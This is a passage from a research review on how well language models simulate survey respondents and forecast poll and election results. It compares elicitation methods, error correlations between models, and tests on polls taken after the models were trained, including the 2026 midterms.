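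Liu and colleagues found that stated percentages matched the shape of the answer distribution better than token probabilities did, but the two methods were about equally good at picking the most popular answer. They asked three open models about 66 countries and regions in the World Values Survey. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match to the distribution, stated percentages scored 0.84 to 0.88 and token probabilities 0.77 to 0.80. For picking the most popular answer, both methods scored between 0.75 and 0.81, with partial credit for near misses.

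The top answer also differed between the two methods on 37% of the questions. Liu and colleagues interpret the stated percentages as a measure of the model's knowledge of a group, and the token probabilities as a measure of how it would answer when playing a member of that group. If a researcher validates a model by its stated percentages and then uses it to play survey respondents, the validation hasn't tested the ability being used.

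Their remedy is a weighted average of the two distributions, with the weight fitted so that the leading answer usually matches the one the model would give. Across six models, the share of questions with matching leading answers rose from 71.6% to 95.6%, while the distance from human opinion rose from 0.288 to 0.338. The mixture is a poor choice for forecasting because it loses about two thirds of the advantage over giving every answer an equal share, which scored 0.363 on the same three datasets in Meister and colleagues' work. It better suits someone who wants a single distribution that also describes the model's own behaviour. Even then, the leading answer fully determines the output only if the model always picks its most probable token, since ordinary random sampling also produces the other answers.

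### One request or many simulated people

A pollster using a language model can simulate respondents one at a time or ask once for the percentages. Gong, Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses*, compared the two methods on 84 policy questions from the 2022 Cooperative Election Study, a survey of about 60,000 American adults. They divided respondents into 20 groups by ideology, gender and race, which gave 1,680 combinations of question and group. For each combination, they had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, answer 20 times as a member of the group, giving its reasons before each answer. Separately, they asked it once for the group's percentages.

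Asking for the percentages in a single request gave a closer match than simulating 20 individuals in 1,299 of the 1,680 cases (77%), measured by normalised Wasserstein distance. Its average distance was 0.09, a little under half that of the simulated individuals. It was also closer on the group's average answer in 73% of cases. The two methods differed most in the spread of opinion. The stated percentages were slightly too varied, while the simulated individuals were far too uniform, with an error about ten times as large. Often all 20 gave the same answer.

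When simulated individuals all give the same answer, the error is large on contested questions but small when the real group is nearly unanimous. If 95% of very liberal women support a policy, 20 simulated women who all support it are off by only five points, and a cautious estimate of the percentages may be off by more. Gong and colleagues found some such cases in which the simulated individuals matched the real group more closely than the estimated percentages did.

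The comparison was somewhat unfair to simulated individuals, because all 20 in a group had the same three-word description, so only random sampling could make their answers differ. Detailed descriptions of real people should help. Dillion, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *LLMs Can Better Capture Human Judgments*, using an international survey on family and gender roles in 32 countries. They gave Llama 3.3 70B the age, sex, education, work, religion and other details of 500 real participants per country. Adding up the model's answers for these participants worked better than asking it 500 times to answer as a random participant, but worse than the best of the direct requests. The survey's final dataset came out after the model's training data ended, so the model is less likely to have recalled the results.

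Dillion and colleagues also tried direct requests for estimates other than a percentage per option. In one, they asked the model for the average answer and the standard deviation, a measure of how far answers typically lie from the average. They then drew a bell curve from the two numbers, cut off at the ends of the scale. Averaging this curve with the stated percentages gave the best match by Wasserstein distance in 21 of the 32 countries for GPT-4.1 and 26 for Llama. By total variation, GPT-4.1 did better with the stated percentages alone.

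Weaker models can lack the numerical skill needed to state percentages. On a second dataset of 144 short moral scenarios rated from −4 to 4, the open model Qwen3-32B produced usable percentages for only 81. GPT-3.5's percentages were also poor, though the bell curve built from its two estimates fitted well. For GPT-5, percentages were among the best methods, whether used alone or averaged with the curve. The usual advice to ask for percentages therefore holds for strong models but needs checking for small ones.

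These comparisons all used post-trained models. Base models might be better at playing many different people, because they haven't been trained to be a single assistant. We can't tell from the SimBench comparison, which changed the kind of model and the method together. Grief-Albert and colleagues varied them separately. Each model took part in simulated interviews and stated percentages, once for all Americans and once for each of six groups: Democrats, Republicans, the very liberal, the very conservative, people with high incomes and Protestants. The table gives the total variation distance averaged over these seven conditions.

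| Model family and size | Interviews, base | Interviews, post-trained | Percentages, base | Percentages, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3, 7 billion parameters | 0.248 | 0.372 | 0.278 | 0.285 |
| Qwen3, 14 billion | 0.263 | 0.458 | 0.236 | 0.213 |
| Olmo 3, 32 billion | 0.274 | 0.427 | 0.223 | 0.185 |

Base models won every interview comparison by a wide margin, but their interviews were hardly better than equal shares, which had an error of 0.271. The interviews beat equal shares in only 11 of 21 comparisons by that measure. They did so in 20 by Wasserstein distance, because their wrong answers tend to fall next to the right ones. Percentages from the largest post-trained model were clearly more accurate, and those from Claude Opus 4.6, a much stronger model, had an error of 0.142. The exception is the smallest pair, whose base model forecast best through interviews.

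Base models had a clearer advantage in reproducing how groups differ from one another. Grief-Albert and colleagues measured the distance between each pair of groups, such as Democrats and Protestants, in the real answers and in the interviews. The base models' groups were about 70% as far apart as the real ones, while the post-trained models' groups were about twice as far apart as the real ones. The base models also ranked the distances more accurately, with rank correlations of 0.61 to 0.75, compared with 0.35 to 0.59 for the post-trained models. The post-trained models' interviews varied too little within groups and differed too much between them, as one would expect from stereotypes.

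Even with the sampling randomness set high, the post-trained models' interviews were still 8 to 14 times as similar in their word pairs as the base models'. Grief-Albert and colleagues suggest that a post-trained model plays an assistant who is playing a Democrat, so the same assistant character shapes every respondent. They also offer a simpler explanation, that post-training just makes output less varied. Their experiment doesn't show which explanation is correct.

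### Matching individuals and matching the whole

A simulator can get more individuals right while its forecast of the overall split gets worse. Suppose 100 people have the same description, and 60 answer yes to a question and 40 answer no. A simulator that predicts "yes" for everyone is right about 60 people, but it forecasts a split of 100 to 0. If it instead predicts "yes" for 60 people picked at random and "no" for the rest, it gets the split exactly right, but on average it is right about only $0.6 \times 60 + 0.4 \times 40 = 52$ people. A prompt change that moved the simulator from random assignment to the majority answer would therefore get eight more people right on average, but it would change the forecast from the correct 60 to 40 split to 100 to 0.

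| Prediction for the 100 people | Individuals right | Total variation | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes" for everyone | 60 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| "Yes" for a random 60 | 52 on average | 0 | 0.48 on average |
| 60% chance of "yes" for each person | 60, if the likelier answer counts | 0 | 0.24 |

The last row avoids the dilemma by giving each person a probability instead of a single answer. The Brier score in the last column measures the quality of such probabilities, and lower is better. For $N$ people and $K$ options it is

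$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{NK}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{i=1}^{K}(q_{ni} - y_{ni})^2$$

where $q_{ni}$ is the probability that the simulator gives option $i$ for person $n$, and $y_{ni}$ is 1 if the person chose that option and 0 otherwise. A simulator gets its best expected score by stating its real uncertainty.

Huang and Lee (2026), in *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations*, looked for this kind of conflict in practice. Three models used six facts about each of 340 respondents to the 2022 General Social Survey to predict how that person had answered two questions about vaccines. Huang and Lee wrote six prompts, which varied whether the person's party came at the beginning, in the middle or at the end, and whether the person was described in casual sentences or as a formal survey record.

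They measured agreement with weighted kappa, a statistic that is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. In effect it is

$$\kappa = 1 - \frac{\text{mean squared error}}{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2 + (\mu_x - \mu_y)^2}$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ are the mean and variance of the predictions ($x$) and of the real answers ($y$). Predicting the majority answer for everyone earns a kappa of zero, so the example of the 100 people can't raise it. More varied predictions can, because they enlarge the denominator. If the squared error rose from 0.50 to 0.52 while the denominator rose from 0.80 to 0.90, kappa would go from 0.38 to 0.42 although the predictions had become less accurate.

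When Claude Sonnet 4.6 predicted confidence in federal oversight of COVID-19 vaccine safety, the formal prompts raised its kappa by 0.046 on average. But they also slightly raised its squared error and moved its predicted distribution 0.036 further from the real one by Wasserstein distance. The same change of style moved the forecasts of GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3 Flash closer to the real distribution.

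Conflict between agreement and distributional fit was the exception, though. Huang and Lee compared distributions in 24 cases, and 17 showed a clear change. Fit improved in 15 of those and worsened in two, both for Claude on this question. With 340 people and two questions, the study shows that the two measures can move in opposite directions, but not how often they do.

The effect of wording suggests caution about any result based on a single prompt. When Huang and Lee gave income as a bracket instead of a dollar amount in the casual prompt, GPT-5.4-mini's forecast on whether vaccines are safe moved 0.118 further from the real distribution, while Claude's moved 0.132 closer. Agreement did not clearly change for either model. An ordinary statistical model fitted to the same six facts had a kappa of 0.34 on one question and 0.48 on the other, and none of the language models clearly beat it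 with the basic prompt.

The right measure depends on the purpose. A digital twin stands in for one real person, so it has to predict that person's answers correctly. A poll forecast only has to predict the share of people who give each answer, and matching more individuals' answers doesn't by itself improve it.

### Confidence and error

*Survey Response Generation* (Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues, 2025) is the largest comparison of response methods. It used ten open models and eight methods to simulate 32 million answers to American and German surveys of political attitudes. Every prompt described one real respondent. Some methods read token probabilities, some made the model pick an option from a list, and others let it write freely and then classified the text. One method asked the model to state the probability that the respondent would choose each option.

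The stated probabilities had the best Brier scores. Token probabilities were often poor, and larger models generally did better than smaller ones. The Brier score depends on knowledge about the person as well as calibration, so a good score alone doesn't prove good calibration. But the token and stated probabilities came from the same models and the same descriptions, so a difference in knowledge probably doesn't explain the gap between their scores.

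Adding up the stated probabilities also gave accurate forecasts for groups. Compared with the most common way of reading token probabilities, this reduced total variation distance by about 0.22 for the 2017 German election and 0.30 for the 2025 one. For the 2016 American election, the reduction was only 0.03 and could have been due to chance. Most of the models were released before the 2025 survey took place, so they can't have recalled its results.

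However, having the model pick one option from a list predicted individuals best on all three vote-choice surveys. Huang and Lee had found the same conflict between predicting individuals and predicting the group as a whole, but with far less data. Having the model write out reasons first did not consistently help with either goal. Token probabilities were also sensitive to how the options were presented. When Ahnert and colleagues reversed the options or replaced their text with letters, the larger models' answers from token probabilities agreed at only 0.27 on a kappa scale, compared with 0.60 for stated probabilities and 0.74 for picking from a list.

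A model can have a good Brier score, meaning its probabilities about people are sensible, without being able to identify which of its forecasts will be wrong. Dillion and colleagues separated these abilities using their moral scenarios, which 727 Americans had rated. GPT models estimated how much people's ratings would vary, rated each scenario themselves and gave a confidence score from 1 to 7 for that rating. The researchers compared the models' ratings with the human average.

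The models predicted disagreement moderately well. GPT-5's estimates of the standard deviation had a correlation of 0.53 with the real one, and two older models managed 0.32 and 0.35. But confidence was nearly useless as a guide to error in the average rating:

| Model | Estimated and real disagreement | Confidence and error in the average | Confidence and error in the distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
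| GPT-3.5 | 0.32 | −0.21 | 0.28 to 0.45 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.35 | 0.20 | about 0 to 0.15 |
| GPT-5 | 0.53 | −0.02 | −0.33 to −0.40 |

All the figures are correlations. If a model's confidence scores were useful, the correlations in the last two columns would be strongly negative, because errors would be smaller when confidence was higher. GPT-4o-mini made larger errors in predicting the average when it was more confident, and GPT-5's confidence was unrelated to its errors in predicting the average.

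GPT-5 did better in the last column, which compares its confidence with the errors in its stated percentages. This is the most hopeful result for getting a model to flag its own bad forecasts. However, GPT-5 was asked how confident it was in its moral rating, not in its forecast, and it was less confident about scenarios on which people disagreed. Those scenarios may also be harder to forecast, in which case its confidence reflects disagreement and only indirectly its own error. The correlation of −0.40 also accounts for only 16% of the variation in error.

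The family survey gave mixed results as well. Llama 3.3's errors in predicting average answers were somewhat smaller when it was more confident, with a correlation of −0.22 between confidence and error across countries and questions. GPT-4.1's confidence was not related to its errors in this way, and when the countries were pooled, higher confidence went with larger errors. In none of these tests did researchers ask a model how likely its percentages were to be close to the poll.

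Past polls may be a better guide to which forecasts are inaccurate than the model is. Gong and colleagues trained a regression to predict the size of GPT-4o-mini's errors from the group and the text of the question. On held-out questions, it explained about 53% of the variation in the error of the stated percentages, measured by Wasserstein distance. For simulated individuals, it predicted errors worse than a constant would. It also explained only 27% of the variation in how far the average answer was off. So a pollster with old results could tell roughly which stated forecasts to distrust, as long as new questions resemble the old ones.

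### The model's own opinion

People tend to overestimate how many others share their choices, which psychologists call the false consensus effect. If models do the same, their forecasts will lean toward their own views, and models with similar views will err in the same direction.

Choi, Hong and Kim (2024), in *People will agree what I think*, adapted the classic 1977 experiment, in which human participants choose between two options in each of four everyday stories, such as writing a term paper alone or in a team of three, and estimate how many people would choose the same. The models available in early 2024 chose too uniformly to compare estimates between those who chose each option. GPT-4 chose to write the paper alone in all 40 of its runs. The researchers therefore told each model which option it had chosen and asked how many people would agree.

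The assigned choice clearly changed the model's estimate in 12 of the 16 combinations of model and story. GPT-4 estimated that 60% of people would vote for a space programme when told it would vote in favour, and 40% when told it would vote against. The gap between the two estimates averaged about 11 percentage points across all 16 combinations, compared with 19 for the people in the original experiment. It ranged from zero for two models on a story about a traffic ticket to 40 points for Mixtral, an open model, on one about a supermarket.

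GPT-4's two figures look like the result of a rule of thumb that a modest majority will agree with whatever "you" chose. The rule makes some sense for a person who knows nothing about others, because their own choice is a sample of one. But a model trained on the opinions of millions of people should hardly change its prediction because of one choice, especially one that the experimenters made up.

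This probably doesn't show the model's own opinion affecting its forecast, because the choice came from the prompt, and forecasts follow other things in the prompt too. When the supermarket story included an argument for the opposite option, Claude 3's gap went from 25 points in favour of its assigned choice to 30 points against it. Asking for step-by-step reasoning removed GPT-4's gap on the space programme but left its gap on the supermarket story almost unchanged. The study is better evidence that old models' forecasts were easily swayed by the prompt than that the models' own opinions shaped them.

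There appear to be no direct tests on newer models, and the indirect evidence is ambiguous. *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models* (2025) asked models whether they agreed with a statement and whether most people would. The models gave the same answer to both questions about 90% of the time. Leakage would produce this result, but so would a model that shares most people's common sense and forecasts their answers perfectly.

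The match is much weaker on value questions. When prompts named no country, the option that Liu and colleagues' models gave the highest token probability also had the largest stated share on only 56% to 68% of questions. So the forecasts aren't copies of the models' own answers, although they could still lean toward them.

A simple theory of leakage doesn't easily explain the results of the vaccine study. Huang and Lee report that 70% of respondents agreed that vaccines are safe, 4% disagreed, and the rest were neutral. GPT-5.4-mini predicted that everyone would agree, which is what leakage would produce if the model believes vaccines are safe. Claude Sonnet 4.6 predicted that 34% would disagree. Huang and Lee didn't ask the models for their own views, but Claude's error is unlikely to have come from its own doubts about vaccines. A more likely cause is that it exaggerated the differences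 between parties.

Models' own opinions do show up when they edit text, a task related to forecasting. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) asked models to improve people's posts while preserving their meaning. The slant the models added correlated at 0.41 with the opinions they expressed when asked directly. Atheism was an exception, since the models spoke well of it but tended to edit posts against it. Editing and forecasting are different enough that we can't assume the same correlation for forecasts. A clean test would train several copies of one model, each to hold a different opinion, and compare their forecasts of the same poll.

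## Tests on polls taken after the models were trained

A model can't have memorized the results of a poll conducted after its training data ended, so such polls remove the biggest doubt about high scores on published surveys. But it can be hard to know when the training data ended. *Imputation of Public Opinion Data with Large Language Models* (2026) compared surveys from before and after the training cutoff, but one of its models, Qwen3-30B, has no documented cutoff. Documented dates can also be wrong, so the safest choice is a survey whose results came out after the model did. Of the paper's surveys, only an American health survey met that standard with certainty for Qwen3-30B.

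Even when the training cutoff is known exactly, a model can predict some later polls by recalling earlier ones. If a president's approval rating was 40% in every poll before the cutoff and is still 40% afterwards, a model can forecast the new figure correctly by repeating the old one. This is a legitimate way to forecast, but it doesn't show that the model can predict opinion on a new question or a change in opinion.

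### What a simulator is worth

Bang and colleagues ran the most informative test of this kind. They gave sixteen models from six developers 961 questions from seven older survey programmes, then 250 questions from polls whose fieldwork began between 1 October and 6 November 2026. The new polls came from nine pollsters in nine countries. Thirteen models forecast the percentage of respondents who would choose each option. The three smallest open models are poor at stating percentages, so the researchers had each one answer as a member of the population and used its rescaled token probabilities as the forecast. None of the models could search the web.

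Respondent worth compares the simulator's squared error with that of a small poll. If $p_i$ are again the real shares and $q_i$ the forecast shares, then

$$V = \sum_i p_i(1-p_i), \qquad G = \sum_i (q_i - p_i)^2, \qquad r = \frac{V}{G}$$

with $V$ and $G$ each averaged over many questions. $V$ is the expected squared error from asking a single random person. Asking $n$ people cuts it to $V/n$, which equals $G$ when $n = r$.

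On a question that splits 60/40, $V$ is $0.6 \times 0.4 + 0.4 \times 0.6 = 0.48$. If the simulator typically misses by ten points, for example by forecasting 70/30, $G$ is $0.1^2 + 0.1^2 = 0.02$, and the simulator is worth $0.48/0.02 = 24$ people. Because the errors are squared, a simulator that typically missed by half as much, five points, would be worth four times as many people, or 96. One that missed by two points would be worth 600.

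| Source of the forecast | Worth on 961 older questions | Worth on 250 new poll questions |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares for every option | 4.4 | 5.4 |
| OLMo-3-7B, a small open model | 6.2 | 6.8 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 10.5 | 16.9 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 20.3 | 32.2 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 20.7 | 34.6 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 23.2 | 49.1 |

The sixteen models predicted the older surveys as accurately as a sample of 6 to 23 respondents would, and the new polls as accurately as a sample of 7 to 49. On a question that splits 60/40, a sample of 49 typically misses by seven points, which is much better than guessing but much worse than an ordinary national poll. The smallest models were barely more accurate than giving every option an equal share. For 101 of the new questions, the result could also be predicted by averaging the real answers to other questions with the same options. This method was as accurate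 as a sample of 13 respondents, which is better than any open model did on the new polls as a whole.

Most of the new polls came from the United States and Western Europe, where every simulator does better, so the higher scores on them don't mean that models predict the future better than the past. Comparing only American questions is fairer. On the older OpinionQA questions, Claude Fable 5.2's squared error was about 26 times smaller than that of equal shares, but on the new American polls it was only 12 times smaller. GPT-6 Astra's advantage fell much less, from 13 times to 10. Claude Fable 5.2's larger drop is what one would expect if it had memorized part of OpinionQA, though the two sets of questions also differ in other ways.

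There is stronger evidence of memorization on the General Social Survey, where Claude Fable 5.2's forecasts were worth 345 respondents and none of the other fifteen models' forecasts were worth more than 91 on the same questions. Still, memorization doesn't explain which models forecast well, because the sixteen models ranked in almost the same order on the new polls as on the old surveys, with a rank correlation of 0.98.

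The training cutoffs came from asking the models, which is not very reliable evidence. The answers were June 2026 for the Claude models and between June 2024 and August 2025 for the GPT models. A later check deals with most of this concern. Bang and colleagues fixed their procedure in advance and ran it once on two weekly poll reports from 9 to 16 November, when they were already using the finished models. The best model was worth 33 respondents, compared with 31 for the best model on the same pollster's earlier reports.

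The forecasts were also much more accurate on some questions than on others, which an average doesn't show. On the older surveys, the worst tenth of questions accounted for half of Claude Fable 5.2's squared error. Its forecast for the median question was as accurate as a poll of 59 people. For a quarter of the questions, it was no more accurate than a poll of 22, and for another quarter it was at least as accurate as a poll of 179.

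If each of the model's forecasts is treated as a poll of 23 people, 96% of the published shares fall within the usual 95% margin of error. So a researcher can put calibrated error bars on a simulator's forecasts, at least on average. But the margin on a 60/40 question is 20 points either way, and it is no narrower on questions the model gets nearly right. The error bars also depend on having tested the model on similar surveys. When Bang and colleagues used other surveys to estimate how many respondents a model's forecast was worth, the estimates ranged from 7% to about 200% of the true figure.

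Respondent worth also tells a pollster how to combine a simulator with interviews. The best weighted average counts the forecast as $r$ extra people:

$$\hat{p}_i = \frac{n\,\bar{x}_i + r\,q_i}{n + r}$$

Here $\bar{x}_i$ is the share of the $n$ real respondents who chose option $i$. In theory, the result is as accurate as a poll of $n + r$ people. In a test on surveys not used to set the weights, adding the models' combined predictions to the answers of 5 real respondents was as accurate as polling 29 people. With 20 respondents it matched a poll of 43, and with 100 it matched a poll of 123. The gain was about 23 respondents each time, which is large for a tiny sample but would add almost nothing to a poll of a thousand.

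### Why sixteen models are hardly better than one

On the older surveys, the best weighted average of the sixteen models was worth 25 respondents, compared with 23 for Claude Fable 5.2 alone. On the new polls, the best average was worth 50 respondents and the best single model 49. Even these small gains are overstated, because Bang and colleagues chose the weights after seeing the answers. If the models' errors were unrelated, the number of respondents each model is worth would add up to 207 on the older surveys and 331 on the new polls.

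The reason is that the models make largely the same errors. For two equally accurate models whose errors have correlation $\rho$, averaging their forecasts multiplies the worth of one of them by

$$\frac{2}{1+\rho}$$

Adding a second model doubles the worth of the prediction if the two models' errors are unrelated, but raises it by only 11% if the errors have a correlation of 0.8. GPT and Claude models of similar strength had error correlations of 0.68 to 0.81, although different companies built them. Across all 120 pairs, the typical gain from adding a second model was 2.7%, about the same as from asking one model twice and averaging its replies.

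Weaker models mostly repeat the stronger model's errors and add some of their own, so they contribute little to an average. Adding more models of the same kind wouldn't help, because averaging can't remove an error that all of them make. Bang and colleagues calculate from the measured overlap in errors that no weighted average of these models could be worth more than 31 respondents on the older surveys or 57 on the new polls. They suggest that the models learned from much the same public record and so lack the same information. Models that can search the web or were trained on survey data might make different errors.

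Because models share errors, agreement between them is also a poor sign that their forecasts are accurate. The squared distance between the two strongest models' forecasts and the real answers was almost three times the squared distance between the forecasts themselves. For example, a pollster might trust forecasts of 62% and 64% from two leading models when the true figure was 50%. Bang and colleagues also tried adjusting the weights according to how far the two models disagreed, but this worked no better than fixed weights.

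Disagreement between models is still informative for some purposes. *Wrong Together* (Zerhoudi, 2026) had six models, most of them older, answer 60 questions from GlobalOpinionQA as random people from 12 countries. The surveys are old, so the models may have memorized the results, but the pattern of errors is useful. About 58% of the variance in the errors was common to all six models, and disagreement can't reveal that part. About 65% of that shared variance was also the same in every country.

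An error that is the same in every country cancels out when countries are compared. If every model overstates support for a policy by 15 points in both Kenya and Japan, each can still get the difference between the two countries right. This is why Zerhoudi found disagreement between models more useful for judging forecasts of differences between countries than forecasts of a single country's figures. When a forecast that was off by more than ten points was compared with an acceptable one, the models disagreed more on the worse forecast 87% of the time for differences and 71% of the time for single figures, against 50% expected by chance.

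Zerhoudi set aside the fifth of the comparisons on which the models disagreed most, which helped modestly. Of the differences between countries that the data were good enough to judge, the forecasts were off by more than ten points for 64% before this step and 55% after it. Using real answers to correct the forecasts helped more. Subtracting the models' average error on each question in seven countries from their forecasts for five others reduced the typical error from 19 points to 13, without changing how much the models disagreed.

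### What real answers add

Bang and colleagues found the same thing within single surveys. They took 246 questions from five weekly US polls by The Economist and YouGov, put the real results of some questions in the prompt and asked for forecasts of the others.

| What Claude Fable 5.2 had to work with | Worth in respondents |
|---|---|
| The question only | 31 |
| Forecasts from twelve other models, averaged with its own | 33 |
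| Real results of three other questions in the survey | 39 |
| Real results of ten other questions | 45 |
| Real results of half the survey | 51 |

The error correlation that makes a second model nearly useless is what makes a real answer valuable. Suppose a model predicts that 50% of people view one politician favourably and 45% view a similar politician favourably. If the first figure turns out to be 42%, the model was eight points too high, and it was probably too high about the second politician as well. Subtracting the eight points gives 37%. When the two errors are equally large and have correlation $\rho$, this correction multiplies the model's worth by

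$$\frac{1}{2(1-\rho)}$$

At a correlation of 0.8, that is a factor of 2.5. Below 0.5, the correction adds more error than it removes.

The gains were largest when the prompt included a result from the same set of similar questions, such as ratings of several politicians. Claude Fable 5.2's worth rose from 23 to 125 on the 61 questions where this was the case, and by 28% on the other 185.

Recent news in the prompt doesn't explain the gain. Claude Fable 5.2's worth rose from 30 to 31 with results from other pollsters in the same week, to 33 with the previous week's report from the same pollster, and to 54 with results from other questions in the same survey. Part of this last improvement may come from information about the sample rather than about the country. All the questions in a survey go to the same respondents, so if the sample happens to lean Democratic, the results in the prompt reveal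 the lean and help the model predict the remaining answers.

The effect is largest for subgroups. Across twenty groups defined by age, race, education, party and similar traits, Claude Fable 5.2's forecasts were as accurate, on average, as polling 27 members of the group. Assuming that every group answered like the country as a whole was as accurate as polling 15. When the prompt included the real overall result, the model's forecasts were as accurate as polling 163 members, which reduces the typical miss on a 60/40 question from about nine points to four.

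Most of the improvement comes from simple arithmetic, because the model's error for a group is usually close to its error for the whole population. Adding the model's predicted gap between the group and the whole population to the real overall result already gives a worth of 116. The model therefore predicts differences between groups fairly well, even when it is wrong about the overall level. Even GPT-6 Luna, the weakest of the eleven GPT and Claude models in this test, rose in worth from 6 to 36 when the prompt included the overall result. In a related test on party groups, the three smallest open models couldn't use the overall result, and their forecasts stayed worse than repeating it.

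The forecasts don't replace interviews with minority groups. When Claude Fable 5.2 was given the overall result, its forecasts for these groups were as accurate as polling 103 Black and 118 Hispanic people, but the weekly polls already included roughly 170 and 200.

The last poll on the same question was a better predictor than any model that hadn't seen it. For 44 questions that came up twice within five weeks, the earlier result was worth 286 respondents, while the models without it were worth 18 to 86. Averaging a model's forecast with the earlier result was at most 1% better than using the earlier result alone. When the prompt included the earlier result, Claude Fable 5.2 changed it by less than a point on average, and its forecasts were worth 390 respondents. This is the only sign in the study that a model could anticipate a change in opinion. No other model clearly improved on the earlier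 result, and the 95% interval for Claude Fable 5.2's gain ran from 4% to about 100%.

### Familiar questions and new ones

A model can do well on a new poll because it has seen many old ones on the same question. In the weekly polls, Claude Fable 5.2 was as accurate as a sample of 75 respondents on questions that appeared in more than one report, and as accurate as a sample of 28 on questions that appeared only once. The second figure is more relevant for most uses, since there is little need to simulate answers to a question that pollsters ask every week.

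Morris, Leff and Enns (2026), in *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, found an even sharper contrast. They work with Verasight, which sells surveys of real people and so would benefit commercially if simulations did badly. But they describe their method in detail and tried to build the strongest simulation they could. They drew 1,000 people from US census data and used about 15,000 real interviews to estimate each person's party, ideology, past vote and news habits. They then asked GPT-5.4 for the probability that each person would choose each answer to 16 questions. These people were composites, not digital twins in the sense of copies of real individuals.

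| Question | Average error per option |
|---|---|
| Which party people would vote for in House elections | 1.8 points |
| Approval of Donald Trump | 2.1 points |
| Statehood for Washington, DC | 8.8 points |
| Federal budget | 11.0 points |
| Awareness of recent events in Venezuela | 12.8 points |

The first two errors are about as large as one would expect from repeating a real poll of 1,000 people. Party and ideology almost determine the answers to those questions, and the simulation had estimates of both for each simulated person. The US operation in Venezuela happened after the model was trained, so the model had no information about it. That can't explain the DC statehood result, because that debate is decades old. Morris and colleagues think the simulation is less accurate wherever answers depend on something other than party.

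Simulating 5,000 people instead of 500 only reduced the average error from 6.8 to 6.7 points, because a larger sample removes only random variation and most of the error was systematic. Not all of the error came from the model, since the estimates of party, ideology and other attitudes were themselves off by 3.6 points on average.

The errors were larger within parties, at 13.8 points for Democrats and 11.7 for Republicans, because the simulation split the members of each party too evenly. By contrast, the Pew study *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, 2026) found that simulated respondents exaggerate the differences between demographic groups. The direction of the error evidently depends on how researchers build the simulation, so no single correction will work for every simulation.

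### Votes and opinions

Elections provide a check that opinion polls can't, because officials count every vote. Researchers could use the US midterm elections of November 2026 to test simulations made before the result existed.

Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* covers 14 competitive Senate races. Five weeks before the election, the researchers simulated 1,000 people in each state and had GPT-6 Sol estimate the probability that each person would vote for each candidate. They then compared both these forecasts and polling averages from the same day with the returns available on 5 November.

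| | Simulated voters | Polling averages |
|---|---|---|
| Root-mean-square error in the winning margin | 8.3 points | 6.4 points |
| Average lean toward Republicans | 5.7 points | 3.8 points |
| Winners called correctly | 9 of 14 | 10 of 14 |

The polls did slightly better than the simulation, and much of the difference comes from the simulation's stronger Republican lean. After subtracting each method's average lean, the remaining errors are about 6 points for the simulation and 5 for the polls. The simulation's lean may come from matching its population to the 2024 election result, which would make it slow to reflect a swing toward Democrats. The errors were largest among young people, independents and people who hadn't voted in 2024, which fits this explanation. The fourteen races were also part of one election and shared the same national swing, so they provide much less evidence than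 fourteen separate elections would.

Both methods were accurate by the standards of opinion forecasting. An error of 8.3 points in the margin is about 4.2 points in each candidate's share. In a close race, this corresponds to a respondent worth of about 145, compared with roughly 245 for the polling averages. No model came near 145 on the 250 new poll questions. Elections are easier to predict because most people vote for the same party each time, and Verasight describes them as arguably the best case for simulation.

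An academic forecast of the House elections erred in the opposite direction. Jonaitis, Corcoran and colleagues (2026), in *Polling Without People*, gave their simulated voters biographies and memories of major events, showed news to some of them, and then took them all through the steps of deciding whether and how to vote. The simulation put Democrats ahead by 18.7 points nationally, compared with 8.7 in the polling average. Jonaitis and colleagues took the gap as a sign of leftward bias in the simulation.

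*The midterms were the largest win for either party in 50 years* (Montanaro and Conley, 2026) put the House vote at 56% to 42%. *Democrats win biggest midterm vote share since Watergate* (King, 2026) reported a provisional count of 56.1% to 42.4%, a margin of 13.7 points. The simulation's margin was five points too high and the polls' margin was five points too low. One national margin can't show which method is better, but it shows the risk of treating polls as the truth when judging a forecast of votes.

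The polls' error also illustrates why forecasting votes differs from forecasting opinions. Morris (2026), in *The bad news — and good news — about how the polls did*, attributes most of the error to turnout. He thinks pollsters reached a politically representative group of people but misjudged which of them would vote. If he is right, the polls measured the public's preferences well but missed the result. Pollsters still disagree about the cause, and Morris isn't neutral, since he co-wrote the Verasight reports and publishes polls himself.

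A vote forecast has to predict who will turn out and allow for people changing their minds before election day. An opinion forecast doesn't, but it has to predict how people will respond to a particular wording on a subject they may never have thought about. Success at one task is therefore weak evidence of success at the other. A simulator that predicted every House poll perfectly would have had a very high respondent worth and still missed the election result by five points.

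### Evidence from the simulation companies

Companies that sell simulated respondents have a commercial interest in concluding that models predict opinion accurately, and most of their public evidence comes from results that already existed. But one company, Aaru, published forecasts before the 2024 presidential election. It simulated voters with AI characters that received news suited to their demographics. Semafor's *An AI polling startup polls bots predicts Harris will win* listed Aaru's odds for the seven battleground states. The odds favoured Trump in Arizona, North Carolina and Georgia, and Kamala Harris in Michigan, Nevada, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin.

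Trump won all seven. Aaru's record of three out of seven isn't quite as bad as it looks, because it gave Harris only a 51% to 53% chance in Nevada, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin. The Brier score of the seven forecasts is 0.226, slightly better than the 0.25 from giving each candidate a 50% chance in every state. After the election, Aaru still maintained that AI was better than traditional polling, according to Semafor's *AI polling company defends wrong predictions on the US election* (2024), but its forecast doesn't support that claim.

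More recent claims are hard to check. *AI polls are fake polls*, a spring 2026 article in Nate Silver's newsletter, notes that a report by Aaru and the consultancy EY gives two cases where a simulation came closer than a survey to a real-world figure, but neither was a prediction made in advance. StatSocial's *Digital Twins Validation Benchmark Study 2* (2026) claims a match within 0.7 points of the 2024 popular vote, but that result was already public when the study came out.

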